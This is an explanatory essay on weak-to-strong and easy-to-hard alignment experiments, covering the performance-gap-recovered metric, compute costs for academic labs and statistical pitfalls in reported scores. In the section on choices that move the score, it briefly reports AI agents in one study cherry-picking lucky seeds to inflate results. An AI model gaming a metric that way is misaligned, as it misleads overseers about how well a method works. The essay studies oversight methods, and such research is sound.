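# Weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard experiments as research templates for academic groups

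## How the experiments stand in for supervising superhuman AI

Weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard experiments are research designs in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Both imitate superhuman oversight, which means supervising an AI system on tasks where it is more capable than its supervisors. In a weak-to-strong experiment, a small, fairly inaccurate language model stands in for the human supervisor and a larger model stands in for the superhuman system. In an easy-to-hard experiment, researchers train a model on easy problems and test it on hard ones. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the weak-to-strong design in December 2023 and tried an easy-to-hard version in the same paper. Academic groups soon adopted both designs, which run on models and datasets that anyone can download.

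### Where human feedback stops working

Developers commonly turn a raw language model into a usable assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several responses to the same request and mark which they prefer. A separate model, called the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. Developers then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Because all of this training relies on the human judgments, the method depends on people being able to tell a good response from a bad one.

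People can usually judge an email or a recipe written by a model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI paper behind the weak-to-strong design, gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, or whether it is safe to run. Any rating they gave would mostly reflect how the code looks to someone who does not understand it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that optimizing a model for human approval also concentrates its mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

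In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's AI model Claude. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, with no human-readable paper. The Lean community certified the proof a day later. Nobody had to read the proof to judge it, because a theorem has an exact statement and a program can check whether the code proves that statement.

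Most of what people want from AI systems has no such checker. Bowkis and colleagues of the UK government's AI Security Institute call tasks without clear evaluation criteria "fuzzy", and they worry most about those on which human judgment is systematically flawed. An example would be deciding whether test results show that a new model is safe. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes how automatic evaluators and signals from the task environment can take over part of the judging. Somebody still has to decide what the evaluators should reward.

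### Studying a problem before it arrives

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, noted that experiments on superhuman oversight were difficult because nobody had a system that broadly exceeded human abilities. According to Burns and colleagues, some earlier research addressed superhuman oversight directly but only through theory and toy problems, while the rest studied people supervising the models of the day, where the difficulty of overseeing a more capable system rarely arises.

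That obstacle has shrunk. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that leading models have passed documented expert baselines on many bounded, well-specified tasks, while people are still more reliable on long tasks and better at genuine novelty. A second obstacle remains however good the models get. Experimenters have to score results against the right answers to find out whether a supervision method worked, and nobody has those answers for a task that is beyond everyone's understanding.

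Bowman and colleagues dealt with both obstacles by using sandwiching, a design the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The experimenter picks a task on which a model does better than non-experts and worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and the experimenter checks their answers against experts' judgments or an existing answer key. In the trial run, two groups of five people each answered 100 multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

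The trial also showed that it is not always easy to hire participants who know less than the model, as the design requires. In each group, one participant did so well without help (84% on the exam questions, against 57% for the other four) that the researchers left that person out of the results.

### The three training runs

Burns and colleagues removed the human participants. They reasoned that the core of the problem is a supervisor less capable than the system it supervises, and that any two models of unequal ability can reproduce this situation. If the tasks are ordinary, the correct answers are also known.

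Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of text. Fine-tuning is a much shorter second stage that adapts the pretrained model to a particular task, usually with labeled examples. Ground-truth labels are the correct answers to those examples, which the experimenter knows and uses for scoring. A held-out test set contains examples that the experimenter keeps out of training, so that a model cannot score well just by memorizing them.

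For each task there are three runs:

1. The experimenters fine-tune a small model on ground-truth labels for half of the training data. This model is the weak supervisor. It then predicts the answers for the other half, and its predictions, mistakes included, become the weak labels.
2. They fine-tune a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the strong student. Its training labels are correct only where the weak supervisor happened to be right.
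3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on ground-truth labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do on this task with good supervision.

Questions that share a passage of text go into the same half of the split, since otherwise the supervisor would be labeling questions about text it had already been trained on with correct answers. On the language tasks, the weak labels are probabilities (say, 70% yes) rather than a plain yes or no, so the student's training data also includes the supervisor's uncertainty.

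The student may outperform its supervisor because pretraining has already given the large model a good grasp of the task, so the weak labels only have to indicate which task is meant. This is not guaranteed, since training rewards the student for reproducing those labels, and with unlimited data and a perfect fit it would reproduce every error and get exactly the supervisor's score. Suppose a small model labels film reviews as positive or negative but keeps misreading sarcasm. A large model that already recognizes sarcasm may find it easier to learn from thousands of these labels whether a review is positive than whether the small model would call it positive. Burns and colleagues describe this as eliciting what the strong model already knows, and they call it weak-to-strong generalization when the student does better than its supervisor.

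To measure how far the student gets, they defined the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

PGR is calculated from the test accuracies of the weak supervisor, the strong student and the strong ceiling. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%. The student has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5, or 50%. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does as well as it would have with correct labels has a PGR of 1. The PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor.

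### What the OpenAI experiments found

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used roughly ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The "GPT-2-level" supervisor in the paper's headline results is a small member of this family, not GPT-2 itself. Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task.

The most encouraging results came from 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, which the researchers converted into yes-or-no questions. Students beat their supervisors in almost every case. When GPT-4 was simply fine-tuned on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap. The share of the gap recovered (PGR) rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student.

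A change to the training objective, the auxiliary confidence loss, did much better. A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. The plain version penalizes the student for departing from the weak label, and the confidence loss adds a penalty for departing from the student's own current guess, rounded to a firm yes or no:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(student, weak label) + α · CE(student, student's rounded guess)

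CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a predicted probability is from its target. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students. Early in training, the student therefore learns mainly from the supervisor's labels. Later, the student's own predictions make up as much as three quarters of the target, so it can keep a confident answer that differs from the supervisor's.

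With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% with plain fine-tuning to nearly 80%. The "about half" figure for plain fine-tuning is a looser summary from the paper's introduction, and comparing it with the 80% understates the gain for that pair. The method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning when the student was small. The researchers also helped the method by setting the rounding cutoff so that exactly half of each batch came out as "yes", which makes sense only because they had balanced the datasets beforehand. They report that this cutoff made little difference for most pairs of models but a significant one in a few settings.

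Results were more mixed on chess puzzles from the website Lichess, where the models had to find the best first move. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, and it passed 40% only in some cases where supervisor and student were close in size. Larger students recovered less of the gap, the reverse of the pattern on language tasks. Bootstrapping, in which the smallest model labels data for a somewhat larger one and so on up to the largest, improved the chess results. In preliminary tests, it brought only small gains on language tasks and none on the third kind of task.

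The third task was reward modeling, using the company's own data on which ChatGPT responses people preferred. Plain fine-tuning usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. An extra round of training on the conversation text, without the human ratings, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

This ranking makes it harder to read the experiments as good news about superhuman oversight. Reward modeling is the closest of the three tasks to the real problem, because it is an actual step in RLHF, and it is where the student gained least. Burns and colleagues presented their methods as proofs of concept, none of which worked in every setting, and listed among their findings that RLHF without further work "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models". In the version that Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) published at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, "will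 likely" became "may".

These results are from 2023, and the figures have changed since. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used the same three runs with two small open models and had AI agents search for better methods. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on a dataset of chat preferences, but one of their top methods brought no measurable gain on a production-scale model. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) still describes weak supervision as typically recovering only part of the gap.

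### Correct labels for easy cases only

In an easy-to-hard experiment, researchers sort the problems in a dataset by difficulty, train a model on the easy ones with correct labels, and test it on the hard ones, for which it has had no labels. For instance, Burns and colleagues trained on chess puzzles with a low difficulty rating and tested on puzzles rated above 2000.

Researchers run these experiments because hard problems are also hard to label. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) cites evidence that even people who hold or are studying for a PhD can get as many as 40% of objective questions wrong in specialized fields. The weak-to-strong approach accepts the faulty labels in the hope that the model will generalize correctly despite them, while the easy-to-hard approach discards the doubtful labels. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) makes the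 same distinction: human supervision on hard tasks may exist but is unreliable in the weak-to-strong case, and it may not exist in the easy-to-hard case.

The two designs represent different problems that people may face when supervising superhuman AI. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the supervisor labels everything and has at best a rough idea of which labels are wrong. In an easy-to-hard experiment, the supervisor knows the limits of their competence and labels only the cases within them. This is a cleaner situation, but it assumes that people can tell the easy cases from the hard ones. Burns and colleagues were unsure which setup would prove more relevant. Bowkis and colleagues see two remaining options for tasks that people cannot judge: improve the supervision itself, or train on tasks that are easier to supervise and rely on the model to generalize to the rest. They add that with the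 second option, developers would have to predict how the model generalizes, because they could not directly check its performance on the hard tasks. The experiments are valuable mainly because researchers can check that performance.

The value of the check depends on how good the analogy is. Burns and colleagues considered an experiment analogous to the future problem if its results do not rest on assumptions that will later break down. They said their own design fell short of this standard because of disanalogies, which are differences from real superhuman oversight that could make the results misleading. For example, future models may copy human errors more easily than today's large models copy the errors of small ones. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), came with open-source code and a $10 million grants program. In it, OpenAI invited other researchers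 to fix the disanalogies, develop better methods and work out when and why the effect occurs.

Improving a method is easier than fixing a disanalogy, because researchers can measure the improvement as a higher PGR in an existing setup. Fixing a disanalogy usually means building a new setup, where the old results may not hold. Why did small labs take up these designs, and did later researchers test the analogy to supervising superhuman AI or assume it?

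## What an experiment costs in models, computing time and people

Small labs could take up the weak-to-strong design because it needs only two language models, a labeled dataset and a few training runs. Burns and colleagues listed this among its advantages. An experiment can use any task with known answers and any pair of models, so researchers can study how results change with model size without access to an expensive state-of-the-art model. It needs no human participants, so they can test ideas quickly. Burns and colleagues added that a good method would be useful before superhuman models exist, because being able to align GPT-4 using only GPT-3-level supervision would make a developer's job easier today.

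Collin Burns, the paper's first author, presented the work to other researchers on December 9, 2023, a few days before it came out, and ended the talk with five reasons to work on the problem. Burns said the experiments need little computing power or set-up, which makes them "very accessible to academics outside of industry". They also resemble ordinary machine-learning research more than any other direction in alignment that Burns knew of, so newcomers could contribute straight away. Burns called the question of whether a student can outperform its teacher interesting in its own right, said that many easy advances were still to be made, and argued that aligning superhuman models could become urgent sooner than people expect.

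The talk was a recruiting pitch that offered grants and prizes, but the paper supports its point about ordinary machine learning. Learning from unreliable labels is an old topic with many established methods. The confidence loss, which did well on the language tasks, is closely related to a technique from 2004, and Burns and colleagues expected many other methods from neighboring fields to work here too. A doctoral student who had worked on noisy labels could start with a list of methods to try.

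### Counting the runs

The code that Burns and colleagues released takes a list of model sizes and works through the combinations. It first fine-tunes a model of each size on ground-truth labels. These models do double duty, as weak supervisors for larger students and as strong ceilings for smaller supervisors. The code then trains a student for every pair in which the supervisor is no larger than the student, including pairs of equal size. For k model sizes, this comes to:

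runs = k + k(k + 1)/2

Two sizes therefore need five runs. For GPT-2 and the larger GPT-2-medium, these are two ground-truth runs, one run in which GPT-2 supervises GPT-2-medium, and two in which each model supervises a fresh copy of itself. The equal-size runs do not enter the PGR calculation, so a group that wants a single PGR figure needs only the other three. The code's example notebook plots seven sizes, from GPT-2 to a model with 14 billion parameters, which takes 35 runs and yields up to 21 PGR values.

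This count covers one dataset, one training method and one random seed, the number that fixes chance elements such as the order of the examples. The whole set of runs is repeated for each combination of dataset and seed. Adding a training method requires fewer runs, because the group can reuse its supervisors and ceilings and train only new students. With a single pair of models, each new method adds one run per dataset and seed.

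Running too few seeds is risky. According to its instructions, the code is not well tested and can be expected to produce results similar to the paper's only "when using large model size gaps and multiple seeds". A small lab can run more seeds if it is willing to wait, but it will find it harder to get models that differ greatly in size.

### Half an hour on one GPU

Researchers train language models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations in parallel. A common rule of thumb for the amount of arithmetic is:

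operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it processes. Training takes about two operations per parameter per token (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how the parameter should change.

By default, OpenAI's code leaves 10,000 weakly labeled examples for the student. If these average 300 tokens and the student goes through them three times, it reads 9 million tokens. Training a student with 4 billion parameters then takes 6 × 4 billion × 9 million, or about 2.2 × 10^17, operations.

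The A100 is a data-center GPU common in academic work. It performs at most about 310 trillion operations per second, according to *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a study of what academics can train on their own hardware. At that speed, the run would take under 12 minutes. Real runs are slower because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data. At 40% of the maximum speed, the run takes 29 minutes, and scoring the student on 10,000 test examples of the same length adds about three more.

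The 40% is an assumption, and a group that uses default settings may not reach it. Khandelwal and colleagues found that estimates based on a GPU's maximum speed were about six times too optimistic for untuned runs, and that tuning the settings made training 4.3 times faster on average. They measured pretraining rather than fine-tuning, so the factor is only a rough guide here, but it would put the run at about 70 minutes.

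Published run times are in the same range. Wen and colleagues used a student with 4 billion parameters and a supervisor with half a billion, and report that each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. This figure is an upper limit and comes from different data, so it confirms only the order of magnitude. They chose this pair partly because the models were small enough for fast experiments but still far enough apart in ability.

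Memory can be a tighter limit than speed. Standard fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter, its latest correction and some running averages. A model with 4 billion parameters therefore takes up 64 of the 80 gigabytes on a large A100, before counting the training examples, and one with 7 billion does not fit. This is why OpenAI's code includes a comment that users will probably need many GPUs for its 7-billion-parameter model. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, fine-tuned a student with 8 billion parameters using LoRA, which saves memory by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of added ones.

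A paper needs many runs. Suppose a group compares plain fine-tuning with four other methods, using the half-billion and 4-billion models, on 22 datasets (as many as Burns and colleagues used) with three seeds each. Each combination of dataset and seed needs one short run for the supervisor, one for the ceiling and five for the students, which together take about three GPU-hours. The study takes roughly 196 GPU-hours, or about two days on four A100s. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of reserving eight A100s on Amazon's cloud for five years at about $650,000, or $1.86 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the study costs around $360. Short-term rental costs more, and failed attempts could multiply the bill several times, but it would still be small next to a researcher's salary.

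Researchers' time is probably the larger expense. In Wen et al., two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on one dataset just to get a fair baseline.

### What academic groups have

The most widely cited figures on academic hardware come from Khandelwal and colleagues' April 2024 survey of 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower. One reported waiting up to two or three days for GPUs, and a professor at a liberal arts college had no cluster, only four desktop-grade GPUs in a single computer. The percentages are rough because the sample was small and recruited by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic Slack channels.

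Larger studies since then have found projects of similar size. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined 5,889 conference papers on large pretrained models and surveyed 229 first authors, most of them academics. The most common set-up was one to four GPUs. The median project had four contributors and lasted 123 days. Where both figures were available, 46% of papers listed fewer GPUs than their first author reported in the survey. Respondents suggested that the difference could come from experiments left out of the paper.

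Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted GPU details from 13,921 papers at three leading conferences on language processing. Among the 2025 papers that gave a number, 36% used one or two GPUs and 12% used nine or more. The median theoretical speed of the hardware used for a paper rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, equal to four A100s. These figures include papers from companies, and only about half of the 2025 papers gave enough detail to count, so the typical university group may have less.

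Four A100s are plenty for the study sketched above but very few compared with what companies own. Princeton announced a purchase of 300 H100s, the A100's faster successor, in the same week that Meta announced one of 350,000, according to Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, published in November 2026, still relies on the 2024 survey to describe academic hardware. It also reports that companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia.

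Academics may not feel short of compute. In *Resource Democratization*, a survey of more than 500 AI researchers, respondents worried more about finding talent and data. Researchers who ran a survey on the subject suggested in an interview with AIhub that this is because academics with little compute have already settled into subfields and projects that need little of it. If so, hardware influences which questions academics ask even when nobody complains about it, and a weak-to-strong experiment is the kind of alignment project that academics with little compute are likely to pick.

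They also give up relatively little recognition. Chen and colleagues found that the fifth of papers using the most computing power accounted for 84% to 90% of all computing power used in 2020–2023, but only 27% to 32% of citations. After adjusting for factors such as topic and year, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation ranking.

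### People, pretraining and frontier models

Experiments with human participants are hard to repeat cheaply. Suppose a sandwiching trial like that of Bowman and colleagues has ten participants, who each answer 100 questions at five minutes each and earn $20 an hour. Together they work for 83 hours and cost about $1,700. A small lab can afford that once, but testing another idea takes another 83 hours, preferably with new people, since the first ten have already seen the questions. With models, testing another idea takes half an hour of computing per dataset and seed.

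Studies that recruit people can also involve paperwork and payments. Even for a questionnaire about GPUs, Hao and colleagues went through an ethics board and gave each respondent a $20 gift card.

Human studies are also noisier for the same effort. A person who gets 75 of 100 questions right has a score with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so small improvements are hard to detect. A model with the same accuracy on 10,000 test examples has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Individual differences add more noise in small groups, as Bowman and colleagues found when they had to exclude unusually able participants.

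Human-judged debate is another design for overseeing superhuman AI. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a person who could not settle the question alone picks a winner. Each verdict requires someone to read the arguments, and changing the debate's rules means collecting new arguments and verdicts.

Labeling would take much longer if people replaced the weak supervisor, even if nothing else in the experiment changed. Burns and colleagues suggested checking their analogy by having third-graders supervise the strongest available models. At 30 seconds per label, children would need 83 hours to produce 10,000 labels. A model with half a billion parameters can label the same examples in under a minute.

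Pretraining a model from scratch is out of proportion to all of this. A lab might want to do it because of pretraining leakage, the worry that a student has already seen human-level answers to the test tasks in its pretraining data. The most direct test is to pretrain two models that differ only in whether those answers were in the data. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long it takes to reproduce models from Pythia, a family of open models with a published training recipe. The table compares their tuned results with the estimate for the five-method study:

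| Work | Time on four A100s |
| --- | --- |
| Weak-to-strong study, five methods | about 2 days (estimate) |
| Pretraining Pythia-1B (1 billion parameters) | 18 days |
| Pretraining Pythia-2.8B | 71 days |
| Pretraining Pythia-6.9B | 170 days |

A controlled comparison needs at least two such models. Training two copies of Pythia-2.8B would occupy four A100s for 142 days, longer than the median project in the survey by Hao and colleagues. Two copies of Pythia-1B would take 36 days, which is feasible for a patient group, but a model of that size may have learned too little in pretraining to be an interesting student. Only 17% of the academics in the 2024 survey pretrained any models with fewer than 1 billion parameters. Some tests of leakage need much less computing time. The released code includes one with image models, in which the student was pretrained without classification labels.

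Money alone does not let an academic group repeat the main experiment, which used frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time. Outsiders cannot download the GPT-4 models or the preference data used in the original experiments, and the charts in the paper by Burns and colleagues omit even the names of the public datasets, for confidentiality. An academic group can still run the same design with other models.

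Public investment will help with pretraining more than with access to frontier models. The British government's AI Research Resource gives academics, companies and public bodies time on supercomputers in Cambridge and Bristol. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the government has committed to making the program twenty times as large by 2030 and has pledged more than £1 billion for the expansion. With a share of the expanded resource, a university group could pretrain its own pairs of models, but it would still need a company's permission to fine-tune that company's best model without restrictions.

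### What small models can hide

These experiments need few resources only if the models are small, but some of the most important results in the original paper appeared only with large ones. For example, the confidence loss helped most when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student, and it did not help small students.

EleutherAI offers a way to compare that gap with the gaps in open-model experiments. If developers increase training text in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. By this rule, the 8-billion-parameter model in EleutherAI's own pair takes about 256 times as much compute to train as the half-billion one, and the factor for the half-billion and 4-billion pair is about 64. The factor for Burns and colleagues is 10 million. The conversion is crude because developers often train small open models on far more text than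 the rule assumes, but Burns and colleagues' gap is so much larger that this error doesn't change the comparison.

EleutherAI estimated where its own pair of models would fall on the original paper's chart, assuming that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters. The pair fell in a region where the confidence loss makes little difference. EleutherAI's own runs gave only weak evidence of a gain, and it warned that its negative results might not hold for larger models. If a university group had invented the confidence loss and tested it on a similar pair, it would have seen a small gain that might be noise, or a slight loss, and could reasonably have dropped the idea.

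A bigger open model narrows the gap but needs more GPUs. The largest student that OpenAI's code supports is Qwen-72B, with 72 billion parameters. Pairing it with the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million, gives a factor of roughly 340,000 by the same rule. According to a comment in the code, this student takes up about 60 gigabytes on each of eight GPUs, even with a memory-saving training method. A single run therefore needs twice as many GPUs as the typical academic can use.

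Other patterns also depend on scale. On the reward-modeling task, Burns and colleagues found that students only slightly stronger than their supervisors usually kept improving throughout training. Much stronger students often improved at first, then lost accuracy well before finishing one pass through the data, as they began to learn the supervisor's errors. A lab with only closely matched models might never see this decline and so have no reason to look for a remedy. Burns and colleagues also found that putting a few weakly labeled examples in the student's prompt, without fine-tuning, worked poorly for small students but matched or beat plain fine-tuning for the largest.

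Small models are still useful for developing methods. Burns and colleagues tuned their methods using only smaller models and 8 of the 22 language datasets, and the confidence loss also worked when they later tested it on the full GPT-4 and the other datasets. It helped more as the gap between supervisor and student grew, a pattern they saw across models of many sizes and then confirmed on GPT-4. An academic group can do this tuning but usually lacks the larger models needed to confirm the results.

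Conversely, a method can work on small models and fail on large ones. This happened when Wen and colleagues moved one of their best methods to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The method used the student's own preferences between two answers to correct the weak labels, but on the production data those preferences were too faint to help. The researchers suspect that they failed to draw out the preferences properly, since they tried only one simple way of asking. They were able to discover the problem because they worked with a company that had a production model to test on.

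## What the gap-recovered score measures and where it misleads

The performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between weak supervisor and strong ceiling that the student closes, suits research papers well. A script calculates it from three accuracies, so nobody has to judge the student's answers. It also puts datasets of different difficulty on one scale. An accuracy of 70% is good if the ceiling is 72% but poor if the ceiling is 95%, and the PGR reflects that difference. Researchers can therefore combine results from 22 datasets and rank five methods in one table. Wen and colleagues call the task "outcome-gradable" because it can be scored this way, and add that most of today's alignment research is not.

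PGR divides one difference by another, so when the gap is small, small changes in accuracy can change the score a lot.

### Five questions out of a thousand

In a public replication on one rented GPU, GPT-2 supervised the larger GPT-2-medium under the default settings of OpenAI's code. GPT-2 scored 65.0%. GPT-2-medium scored 69.9% when trained on correct labels and 65.5% when trained on GPT-2's labels.

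PGR = (0.655 − 0.650) / (0.699 − 0.650) = 0.005 / 0.049 ≈ 0.10

The reliability of this figure depends on the size of the test set. The default dataset in the code from Burns and colleagues is SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. The code pairs each question with either the right answer or a wrong one, and the model judges whether the answer is right, so guessing scores about 50%. The code is set to use 10,000 test questions, but SciQ's test set has only 1,000, so it uses them all. The student therefore got 655 questions right and its supervisor 650, which means the PGR of 0.10 comes from a difference of five questions.

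A different set of 1,000 questions would have produced slightly different scores. The standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is √(0.655 × 0.345 / 1,000) ≈ 0.015 for the student's accuracy, or 15 questions. Dividing by the gap of 49 questions gives an error of about 0.3 in the PGR, so this result would be unsurprising if the true PGR were anywhere from −0.2 to 0.4.

Errors in the other two accuracies matter too. As long as the errors are small compared with the gap,

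error in PGR ≈ √(e_student² + (1 − PGR)² · e_weak² + PGR² · e_ceiling²) / (ceiling − weak)

where each e is the standard error of one accuracy. For the replication this comes to 0.41 if the three errors are independent. In practice they partly cancel, because all three models answer the same questions and an unusually hard set lowers every score. The comparison between student and supervisor depends only on the questions where exactly one of them is right. If there were 200 of those, the standard error of the difference would be √200 ≈ 14 questions, which brings the error in the PGR back to about 0.3.

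The table shows how the error shrinks with a wider gap or a longer test. It includes only the error in the student's accuracy, which we assume is 65%.

| Gap between supervisor and ceiling | Error in PGR, 1,000 test questions | Error in PGR, 10,000 test questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 10 points | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 30 points | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Halving the error in the gap-recovered score takes four times as many test questions. With GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium, a group would need about 38,000 questions to get the error down to 0.05. With models further apart in performance, it would need only 1,000. But a wider gap also changes the experiment, and results from a wide gap may not hold for a narrow one, as happened with the confidence loss.

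Averaging over more random seeds reduces the noise from chance differences between training runs, but it does little about a test set that happens to favor one of the models. OpenAI's code runs a single seed by default. With SciQ, a new seed also changes which questions appear with their correct answer, so extra seeds vary the test slightly.

Using many datasets also helps, but counting wins, or bolding the winner for each dataset in a table, can make weak evidence look much more convincing than it is. EleutherAI found that the confidence loss beat plain fine-tuning on 16 of 21 datasets. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that favorable would occur only about 1.3% of the time. But two tests that account for the size of the differences gave probabilities of 13.5% and 7.9%, and EleutherAI called the evidence weak.

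### Choices that move the score

PGR stops making sense when the supervisor beats the ceiling. If the supervisor scores 70%, the ceiling 69% and the student 68%, the formula gives (−2) / (−1) = 2, so the worst of the three models appears to recover 200% of the gap. The plotting notebook that Burns and colleagues released leaves out such pairs and takes the median of the rest. This rule appears in a comment in the notebook but not in the paper's definition of PGR. Leaving the pairs out is reasonable, but a paper should report how many there were, because in those pairs the larger model was no better than the supervisor even with correct labels.

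The rule does not help with pairs whose gap is barely above zero. Suppose the supervisor, the student and the strong ceiling model are equally accurate, and their scores differ only by chance. Whenever the supervisor happens to score low, both the student's lead and the apparent gap grow. If the errors are of similar size, the median PGR is 0.5, which looks like a respectable result even though there was no gap to recover. This effect cannot explain why GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap on language tasks, because the gaps there were wide. In the December 2023 talk, Burns described a supervisor with about 60% accuracy and a student with over 80%. The effect is a real danger for a lab with two small, similar models. EleutherAI avoided it by excluding four datasets on which all its models were nearly perfect, and disclosed the exclusion.

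A second choice is when to stop training. A student's accuracy can peak before training ends, so an experimenter who checks it against the correct answers along the way can stop at the peak. Burns and colleagues found that this raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modeling. On language tasks, the gain was 15 points over training to the end and 10 points over a legitimate stopping rule that used only weak labels. They called the practice cheating and not a valid method, because nobody would have the correct answers when overseeing a real superhuman model. They also noted that picking the best of several noisy measurements slightly overstates the accuracy.

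With this kind of stopping and extra training on the conversation text, Burns and colleagues reported a PGR of 30–40% on reward modeling, roughly level with the other tasks. They labeled this an illustration of what ideal stopping could achieve. Quoting the number without that label makes the weakest of their three results look much better than it was.

Researchers can also use the test answers less directly, by trying many methods and keeping the one with the best score. Suppose a group tries ten equally good variants, and each PGR has an independent error of 0.3. On average, the best of the ten will look 0.46 better than it is. With an error of 0.05, it will look only 0.08 better, so small gaps make this problem worse too. Burns and colleagues disclosed in a footnote that they had checked students against the correct answers while developing their methods. They held back GPT-4 and about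 half of the language datasets, which limited the risk. In the study by Wen and colleagues, AI agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some cherry-picked lucky seeds.

The score can also rise without a better method if the student gets extra training that the ceiling does not. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 65% and the ceiling 80%, for a PGR of 0.25. Extra training then lifts the student to 70%, and would lift the ceiling to 85% if the ceiling also received it. The PGR is now 0.50 against the old ceiling but 0.40 against the new one. When Burns and colleagues tested extra training on conversation text, they used a ceiling that had also received it, so the gain they reported does not come from this mistake. An academic group can make the mistake without noticing if it tunes its student for weeks but trains its ceiling once with default settings.

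### The missing baseline

PGR compares the student with its supervisor and its ceiling, but not with the same large model before fine-tuning. A pretrained model can often do a task when the prompt describes it without giving examples, which researchers call zero-shot prompting. Suppose the supervisor scores 40%, the ceiling 80% and the student 50%, for a PGR of 0.25. If the model already scored 55% with a good prompt before fine-tuning, training on the weak labels lowered its score by five points, but the PGR does not show this.

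In the original chess experiments, Burns and colleagues found that students with much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. The models had seen many chess games in pretraining. On seven language tasks, zero-shot prompting worked poorly at most model sizes but much better for the largest models. When Burns previewed the paper, an audience member asked whether the student would have done better by ignoring the weak labels, and Burns answered that zero-shot prompting was competitive only for the very largest models, such as GPT-4.

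That is a partial answer, since the largest models are also the stand-ins for superhuman AI. Burns and colleagues published both comparisons, but their main PGR charts have no zero-shot line, and the scripts they released for running and plotting experiments do not calculate one, so a group that follows the scripts will leave it out by default. They gave prompting less weight because it probably benefits more than fine-tuning from pretraining leakage, which they presented as a conjecture to test. Even if the conjecture is right, a zero-shot score requires no training and shows whether the weak labels contributed anything. Wen and colleagues included one, with a carefully optimized prompt.

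*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a different comparison, the outperforming ratio:

OPR = error of the strong baseline / error of the student

Error here means excess error, the part that a better model could avoid. The strong baseline is the large model fine-tuned directly on the limited supply of correct labels. If the ratio is below 1, using those labels directly would have been cheaper and more accurate than weak supervision. This matters to anyone who wants to use the method today, but less for the analogy with superhuman oversight, where there may be no correct labels to train the strong model on.

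### What a good score leaves open

A high PGR shows that a student recovered much of the accuracy it could have reached on a task with known answers. Students with the same PGR can still behave very differently. If the supervisor gets 600 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right, the student 750 and the ceiling 900, the PGR is 0.5. One student with that score could keep all 600 of the supervisor's right answers, correct 150 of its errors and copy the other 250. Another could correct all 400 errors and make 250 new ones on questions the supervisor got right. If the supervisor reviewed their work, it would approve all of the first student's mistakes. It would object to all of the second student's mistakes, but also to 400 of that student's correct answers.

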